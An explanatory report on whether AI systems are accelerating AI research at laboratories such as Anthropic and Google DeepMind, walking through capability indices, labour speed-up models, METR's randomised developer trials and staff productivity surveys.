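# Is AI Speeding Up AI Research? The Evidence Across Laboratories

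## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

AI research is the work of designing, training, testing and improving AI models. Leading AI companies now use the models themselves for part of this work, including writing code, running experiments and analysing results. The idea that this could feed on itself is old. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the paper, some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in current practice, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

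Two reports from the autumn of 2026 reached different conclusions about two companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, gave the view of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, that its research showed no significant overall acceleration. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, evaluates AI models and assesses developers' claims. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, it judged that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings could be true, since the two companies work differently, or one could be an artefact of how it was measured. There is no common dataset that would settle the question, and what outsiders know about AI's role in AI research depends, as Toner and colleagues put it,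 on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Some of the conflict may also be verbal, because people use "speeding up AI research" for several different things.

### One research cycle

A researcher might suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone first has to decide whether the idea is worth testing ahead of many others. If it is, the researcher changes the training code, builds a new dataset and fixes whatever breaks. The experiment then runs on a cluster of specialised chips. Chips are scarce, so experiments wait in a queue, and a team will usually try an idea on a small model before a large one. Somebody monitors the run in case it fails, which takes skill when the run is big. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a matter of rules of thumb and interventions on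 the fly. After the run, the researcher checks whether the model's improvement is real or just noise, and whether it would hold at a larger scale. If the results are good, the team combines the change with other successful ones in the large training run that produces the next model.

A research cycle is one effort of this kind, with a start, an aim and an outcome. It can be as small as a single project or as large as a model generation.

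AI helps with some parts of the research cycle more than others. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and allocate computing power, and research engineers, who write the code and keep the experiments running. At the time of their workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering. One participant from a leading company was using internal AI tools to make about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Less is known about how well AI chooses ideas. Chan and colleagues point out that existing tests of AI focus on software engineering and mostly skip generating and ranking ideas, though they cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

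### Four quantities

The share of work done by AI is the easiest measure to count and the one companies publish most often. For example, Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generated half of the new code at Google. A similar measure is the amount of output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

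Uplift is how much faster a person completes the same work with AI than without it. A machine learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. A person who picks tasks that AI does well will report a large uplift, but that uplift may not carry over to the rest of their work.

Overall acceleration is the rate at which a whole laboratory's models, rather than one person's work, improve now, divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. The ratio cannot be interpreted without knowing the earlier period. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy uses a different baseline, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically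 accelerating AI research right now*, summarises as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to the research. The same data could show a doubling against one baseline and not against the other.

AI-caused acceleration is the part of overall acceleration that would not happen without AI's help. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody can rerun the year without AI. A laboratory may also speed up because it bought more chips, hired more people or found a better training method. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration that requires the pace to double. In Cotra's summary, it also requires that AI doing the research be a plausible explanation, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

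AI can write most of a laboratory's code while barely speeding up the improvement of its models. Suppose AI writes 90% of the code at a laboratory whose chips can run ten experiments a week. Before the AI arrived, the researchers always had more than ten experiments ready to go. Now they have forty ready, but the chips can still run only ten. Unless the AI also helps the researchers pick better experiments or get more out of each one, the models improve at the old rate. If the laboratory then doubles its chips, its models may well start to improve faster, and a careless observer will credit the AI with a gain that came from the extra chips.

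Google reported in October that it had found no significant acceleration, although AI was automating some components of the research with humans still involved. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argues that if the pace of progress did double, researchers would have to be working much more than twice as fast, since their labour is only one of the inputs to progress.

### How a capability index works

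Researchers usually measure how fast AI is improving with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that yield a score. According to *Interpreting ECI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then score near the maximum, and further gains no longer show. To track progress for longer, researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, and Google DeepMind has the GCI.

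The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. Suppose one model scores 80% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while a second model has taken only the hard one and scored 50%. The first model's results show how much harder the hard benchmark is. The second model's result then places it above the first and indicates roughly how well it would do on the easy benchmark. With enough models and enough overlap in the benchmarks they have taken, a computer can work out the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together.

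The formula that Epoch AI uses is short:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. In Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult benchmarks, raising a model's expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more index points on WeirdML, which is shallow, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which is steep.

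*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted an earlier version of it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit used no release dates or figures for computing power. This is a strength, because any trend over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption.

The pace of progress is the slope of the index plotted against model release dates, or how many units models gain per year. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the leading models and let its slope change once. The best fit put the change in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, making progress 1.95 times as fast.

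Only that ratio is meaningful, because the units are arbitrary. If every capability and difficulty were multiplied by ten and every steepness divided by ten, the formula would predict the same scores. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a capability of 2.65 in the paper. On the published index it has 150, because Epoch AI chose to set it at that value and an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. Ten points a year on one company's index may therefore be a different pace from ten points a year on another's.

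Even the ratio depends on the choice of curve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the S-shaped curve in the formula determines what counts as an equal step in capability, and that other curves can fit the data just as well. The essay concedes that using another curve would leave the broad picture much the same. It objects more to the method's use of the same basic curve shape for every benchmark, since real benchmarks follow that shape only approximately.

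Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scores with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes successfully half the time. One unit of capability corresponded to a roughly fortyfold longer time horizon, so linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many index points per year, not twice as much useful work or twice as many discoveries.

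Saturation distorts the slope in more than one way. Some benchmark questions contain errors, and once a model answers all the others correctly, its score can't reflect further improvement. Small differences in score near the ceiling also translate into large differences in estimated capability. On a benchmark with a steepness of one, going from 88% to 95% is worth one unit of capability, the same as going from 50% to 73%, so a few lucky answers near the ceiling can look like a large gain. To guard against this, Epoch AI leaves out any model that lacks at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Harder benchmarks leave more room for improvement, but almost every model scores close to zero on them while they are new, and Ho and colleagues think their method then overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty. It is also hard to design one test that stays useful as models improve. *A benchmark is a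 sensor* explains that spreading a thousand questions over a wide range of difficulty makes the measurement at each level noisier than concentrating them in a narrow range.

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data. With moderate noise, and when every model sped up, it caught a true doubling of pace within two or three months. When they simulated no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. On its own, a bend in an index is little more than a reason to examine what a laboratory has been doing.

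Two indices can also disagree because they contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that he could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's diverged. His best guess was that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks that a model does on its own, while mathematics accounts for more of the movement at the top of Epoch AI's.

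### Two kinds of independence

Outside evidence is worth more when it is independent, and the word covers two separate requirements here.

An assessor should not answer to the laboratory it assesses. Google assessed itself. METR, which assessed Anthropic, was more independent but still had ties to the company. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals.

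Despite those ties, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the company's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." METR's willingness to publish these criticisms is good evidence that it reached its own conclusions, but nobody else can check its reasoning without the evidence that Anthropic removed.

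Google DeepMind funded the measurement work by Ho and colleagues and employed two of the five authors. The team published its code, so outsiders can at least examine the method.

The other requirement is that the laboratories' results should not share a cause. If three developers speed up in the same year because they all adopted the same technique, their speedups reflect one event and should not be counted as three separate confirmations that AI is accelerating research.

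This is close to what happened in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The timing matched the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and progress among these models was two to three times as fast as among others. Several changes happened together over those months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. All of this could have happened without AI doing any of the research. The three measures that showed acceleration also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

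Measures can also agree because they share a cause. Ho and colleagues noted that the bend they found in 2024 matched METR's data on time horizons, where the doubling time had fallen from about seven months to four. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that both measures bend because designers build benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. The flat result on WeirdML is some evidence that the choice of test matters, but it is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

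A cause shared by all laboratories can hide a real effect of AI as easily as it can create the appearance of one. If every developer gained equally from AI, comparing them would show no difference, however large the gain. The most useful comparison would be between two laboratories that use AI to very different degrees but are otherwise alike. Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't fit that description, because they score their models on different indices and one of them took its own measurements.

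## How faster work turns into faster progress

A large gain on one task shrinks on its way to a laboratory's overall pace, and simple arithmetic explains much of the shrinkage. Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, covers the basic case. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes the coding eight times faster. The 20 hours of coding become 2.5, the other 20 hours stay as they were, and the same work now takes 22.5 hours. The whole job goes about 1.8 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work runs g times faster, then

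speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/g)

Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the researcher in this example could never work more than twice as fast.

A shortage of chips for experiments can then shrink the gain further.

### Working back from a doubling

In a November 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra starts from METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic and infers how much faster the company's researchers would have to work to achieve it.

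The model splits progress into the computing power used for training and algorithmic improvement, which lets a laboratory get more out of the same chips. Cotra measures algorithmic improvement in compute multipliers. A new method has a multiplier of three if it helps as much as tripling the computing power would. A laboratory that triples its training compute in a year and also finds methods with a combined multiplier of three has increased its "effective compute" ninefold.

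Since the two factors multiply, their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale, where every tripling is a step of the same size. Let c be the yearly growth in training compute and s the yearly growth in compute multipliers, both on that scale. Progress is c + s. If c does not change, the new growth rate of multipliers, s′, has to double the total by itself:

c + s′ = 2(c + s), so s′/s = 2 + c/s

If compute multipliers and training compute had been contributing equally, multipliers must grow three times as fast as before. If multipliers had been contributing twice as much as training compute, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra estimates that multipliers must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

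Finding compute multipliers takes labour, and it also takes computing power to test the ideas. Cotra combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If labour L and experiment compute E matter equally, the formula is

s ∝ L^0.5 × E^0.5

Doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles s, while doubling labour alone multiplies s by only about 1.4. If compute stays fixed, labour must grow by the square of the desired increase in s, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

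These figures are labour speed-ups. They measure how many times faster a laboratory's researchers would have to do all their work, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding, to match the effect of its AI tools. A labour speed-up is worth more than increasing the number of researchers by the same factor, because ten people working together rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares a labour speed-up of ten to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

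Cotra ends up at roughly ten, slightly above the top of the range, because ideas get harder to find. Researchers tend to pick the easiest improvements first, and each later one takes more work. In the past, steady growth in staff and computing power made up for this. At three times the old rate, though, a laboratory uses up eighteen months' worth of ideas in six months. It reaches the harder ideas a year early, without the extra staff and chips that the year would have brought. AI has to compensate for the shortfall, so the labour speed-up must keep growing just to hold the pace at double.

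Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doubling is an average over the year to October 2026, while the staff were describing the help they had at the end of that year.

AI may also have caused only part of the doubling. METR tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, infers from METR's estimates that AI caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. If c and s are equal, an acceleration of that size requires multipliers to grow 2.4 times as fast, and a starting labour speed-up of about 5.8 rather than 9.

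### Working forward from a labour speed-up

The same model can run in the other direction. With c and s equal, and compute growing as before,

overall acceleration = (1 + √L) / 2

where L is now the labour speed-up. A labour speed-up of 4 gives an acceleration of 1.5. A labour speed-up of 1.55, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered in April 2026 as a low-confidence guess for Anthropic, gives only 1.12.

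A 1.12-fold acceleration would be very hard to detect. A capability index that had been gaining ten points a year would gain 11.2, and after six months it would be only 0.6 points above the old trend. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. With estimates that vary this much, a laboratory's researchers could all be working 50% faster and an analyst of its index might still find no significant acceleration.

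Redwood Research uses different constants and gets larger effects. It gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and attributes two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to growth in training compute. A fourfold labour speed-up then makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3, compared with about 8 in the AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understood it.

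Anthropic's own estimate implies a far higher figure, about 40. Its documentation for Mythos Preview, the model in Redwood Research's title, mentioned a productivity gain of about 4 and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that gain. With Redwood Research's constants, a labour speed-up of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast, not twice. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's figure of 4 came from a survey that mostly captured impressions and never measured a labour speed-up. If so, the 40 reflects the survey's scale and isn't comparable with 5.3 or 8.

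### What eight times as much code implies

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But when AI makes coding faster, people may write more code or spend the time they save on something else. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa asked what labour speed-up would fit Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, that the new code was as good as the old, and that researchers divided their time to produce the most research.

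Much then depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the way people need left and right shoes. Amdahl's law describes this case. Under Kwa's assumptions, researchers would then never write more than twice as much code as before, however fast the AI, because the rest of their work could not keep up. An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions, unless much of the new code is padding.

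Above zero, very different situations can produce the same eightfold rise. If extra code soon loses its value, researchers spend less of their time on it. For code output to rise eightfold anyway, AI must have made coding enormously faster. If code substitutes well for other work, researchers pour nearly all their time into it, and a modest gain in speed is enough. Kwa worked through a range of values:

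| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The labour speed-up stays near 2.8 in most of the table, even where the extra code is worth little. When σ is 0.5, coding takes up 17% of the time instead of half, and most of the gain comes from having about two thirds more hours for other work. When σ is 3, the gain comes from the extra code. Kwa points out that the steadiness is partly luck, because the result is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to the eightfold figure used here.

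With c and s equal, putting 2.83 into the simple model above makes compute multipliers grow about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.34 times as fast, so eight times as much code produces about a third more progress a year. Kwa used Redwood Research's exponents and got 1.77, but his figure leaves out the progress that comes from growth in training compute. Including it, with Redwood Research's split, lowers the result to about 1.5.

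These estimates depend on how much the code is worth. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa used a middle value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, to reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. He combined this with a version of the model in which AI helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, and estimated a labour speed-up of 1.84 to 2.08 times. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

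He responds to the objection that AI writes wordier code than people do by pointing out that code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't explain most of it. Kwa's central estimate is that coding tools alone speed up labour by a factor of about 2.5.

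Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, objected that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's basic formula, which takes the square root, then gives a labour speed-up of about 1.6, nearly the same as Redwood Research's guess of 1.55. That speed-up implies an overall acceleration of about 1.13. The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with anything from a barely visible change in pace to a substantial one, depending on the quality of code that outsiders can't inspect.

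### How well the assumptions hold

The exponent on labour makes the largest difference. A low value means that experiments matter much more than people do. Redwood Research considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With its other constants unchanged, doubling progress takes a labour speed-up of about 3.7 if the exponent is 0.7 and about 21 if it is 0.3. Setting c and s equal raises the figure for 0.3 to about 39.

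Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if AI supplied abundant research labour. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power, so abundant extra labour would not speed up research enormously.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without hitting a bottleneck. In his view this rules out the strictest versions of the bottleneck argument, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without ever bigger training runs. Davidson's argument depends on labour having caused the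 doubling. If extra chips produced much of it, it is weak evidence of what labour can do alone. Davidson also thinks part of the recent gain came because progress had become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks for the coming year, but according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

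The model also assumes that computing power follows its earlier trend, which for training compute means that it keeps growing at the same rate. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You shows the company's spending rising from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Such rapid growth is consistent with the model if it was equally rapid in the baseline period. METR saw Anthropic's internal figures and, according to Lorica's summary, is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

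Experiment compute is harder to ignore. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a laboratory whose researchers speed up has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. If labour and experiment compute both triple, compute multipliers grow three times as fast. When c and s are equal, doubling overall progress then takes a labour speed-up of three rather than nine. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra experiment compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half.

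Whether the added chips lower AI's share of the acceleration depends on why the company bought them. If it bought them only because AI had made its researchers faster, their effect counts as AI-caused acceleration. If growing revenue would have paid for them anyway, Tadepalli's lower share is right. In both cases, limits on experiment compute would slow this kind of progress, as he concludes.

A simpler problem is delay, because a trend line through released models shows the results of research done some time earlier with the help of weaker AI. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and no other change in pace. He thinks counting recent internal models rules out that reading, and doing so raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Including internal models shortens the delay but can't remove it, since even an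 unreleased model is the product of earlier work.

In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated the delay as reassuring, arguing that if AI had caused the faster progress behind Mythos, an earlier model was responsible, not Mythos itself. Redwood Research draws the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause a larger one.

Kwa also assumes that people move to wherever the new bottleneck is. Researchers who no longer need to code all day would have to spend the freed time choosing ideas and interpreting results. They may not, because writing code with AI is often fun, as Kwa concedes, and company policy or habit can also keep people coding. Moving staff also doesn't help much when the bottleneck is a queue for chips. But Kwa assumed that AI gives no help outside coding, which is probably too pessimistic. If AI made the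 other half of the job just 1.3 times faster, his labour speed-up would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Records of how Anthropic's researchers now divide their time would narrow the range of σ, and so help show how much of the extra code turns into research.

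## Experiments and surveys on how much AI helps researchers

To measure how much faster AI makes someone, you have to compare the time their work took with the time the same work would have taken them without AI. An experiment can approximate this comparison by randomly choosing which tasks people do with AI, while a survey asks people to imagine it. METR used both methods on the same people in a trial in early 2025, and the two methods gave different answers about whether AI had helped.

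### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers worked on large projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most developers chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

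Listing the jobs before random assignment mattered because earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or code changes, which can increase with AI even when no more work gets done.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning experts 38%.

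The developers had recorded their own hours, so they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, which they could not observe. Surveys about AI and productivity rely on the same kind of estimate, and the trial showed that experienced people can misjudge even whether AI made them faster or slower.

The size of this error in other settings is unknown. METR knows of no other study that has measured both the real and the perceived effect on the same people. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warned that many of the causes were specific to the setting. The developers were also not AI researchers, and the trial covered only software work.

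The slowdown found in the trial no longer describes current tools. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. The trial's warning about self-reports still applies.

### How the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using coding agents, AI programs such as Claude Code that write, run and correct code while the developer does something else. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data had become an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping.

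One reason was that more developers declined to join the study because they would have to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more of them to decline. Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

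A few missing tasks like that can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer withholds the tenth task, the experiment will show no gain at all. METR argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, but in this example one task in ten accounts for the whole gain.

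Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. If a developer gives a task to an agent, works on something else for an hour, and then spends ten minutes checking the result, the task could count as ten minutes or seventy. Running several agents at once makes the problem worse. Some developers also abandoned tasks when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others said the finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests they wrote.

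For the original developers, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures correspond to an uplift of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks missing from the data are those with the most to gain from AI. METR believes that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, when it found a 19% slowdown. But it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more, so the difference between the two results can't be safely credited to better tools.

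METR proposed several ways to fix the experiment. Shorter, more intense trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to take part and follow the rules. METR could also set the tasks itself so that developers couldn't withhold any, but these tasks would be less like their normal work. Or it could randomise developers instead of tasks, with each developer using AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and the results would be noisier.

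METR's other three proposals do not use randomised comparisons. They are to study records of how developers use AI, combine carefully worded questionnaires with studies of how people spend their time, and keep testing what agents can do on their own. These methods may become more attractive as AI improves, because the half of a randomised experiment that people do without AI gets slower and more expensive relative to the half they do with it.

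### Time saved and value gained

Even perfect time records would not show how much AI helps, because people who have AI choose different work. In a note on how people reallocate their time, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer's daily output goes from four documents and 0.8 of a code change to four of each.

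The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.67. The new day's work would once have taken 24 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 3. How much more valuable the new day is depends on how useful the extra code changes are, which neither number measures. In METR's example, value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so the new day is 2.24 times as valuable as the old one.

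Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always falls between the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new ones. The gap between those two uplifts widens when AI makes some tasks very quick. METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task", by analogy with buying a luxury car at a deep discount. The discount is huge, but the buyer would never have paid the full price. The rule also assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task, which the developers in the 2025 trial did not.

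METR (2026) studied 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats time savings on AI-assisted work as an upper limit on productivity gains, and believes the true gains in this study were substantially lower.

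METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about value gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2. METR designed two of those questions to give roughly the same answer, but they did not, so the wording alone changed the result noticeably.

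Even the answers about value may have been too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Looking back, respondents also thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in the 2025 trial held a similar belief, that AI had cut their time by 20%, which is an uplift of 1.25, but METR measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the comparison is loose. The survey also had a selection problem, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

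### Anthropic's polls

Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly. In a 2025 survey, 132 engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. They reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. About 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not have done otherwise, and some of it may be Cadillac tasks.

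The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll about Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, answered by 130 members of the company's research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic published a similar figure, a geometric mean of about 4, in its documentation for the model. It called the result consistent with its own experience but did not give the wording of the question.

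Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that nobody outside the company could tell what the figure meant. It could mean a labour speed-up of 4, but Greenblatt considered that very unlikely, and wrote that believing it would cut his median forecast for a fully automated coder from four years away to 1.3. It could also mean that staff would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI. That could easily be true even if the labour speed-up were much lower, because many of those tasks might not be worth doing without AI.

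The previous section's guess of 1.55 was his, and he put research engineering alone at 1.75. He also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. He had not done a survey of his own to support these numbers. His stronger point was that Anthropic had published a figure with radical implications and almost no information that would let readers check it.

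Anthropic has since supplied part of what he asked for. It described the survey's method in the documentation for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic explained that the fourfold figure referred to "the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless", which excludes Cadillac tasks. Taken literally, the figure is the uplift on old tasks, and so a minimum for the gain in value. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think instead about the tasks they do now, which would inflate their answers. Anthropic conceded that many respondents may not have thought carefully about such distinctions, and that the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than 4. It still considered it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

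It is hard to say how much lower the true uplift is. In the 2025 trial, developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they really took 1.19 times as long, about 1.5 times what the developers believed. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, their reported uplift of 4 would really be about 2.7. The error could also be carried over as a difference of 39 percentage points. An uplift of 4 means that tasks take 25% as long as without AI, and adding 39 points makes that 64%, an uplift of about 1.6. This second result is almost exactly Greenblatt's guess, but it doesn't confirm it, because there is no reason to prefer the second method or to assume that researchers using Mythos Preview err as much as developers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

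Other evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that quick impressions tend to overrate AI. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic expected both numbers to fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. The company also looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. Since Anthropic followed up only positive claims, it would have missed any contributions that people had underrated.

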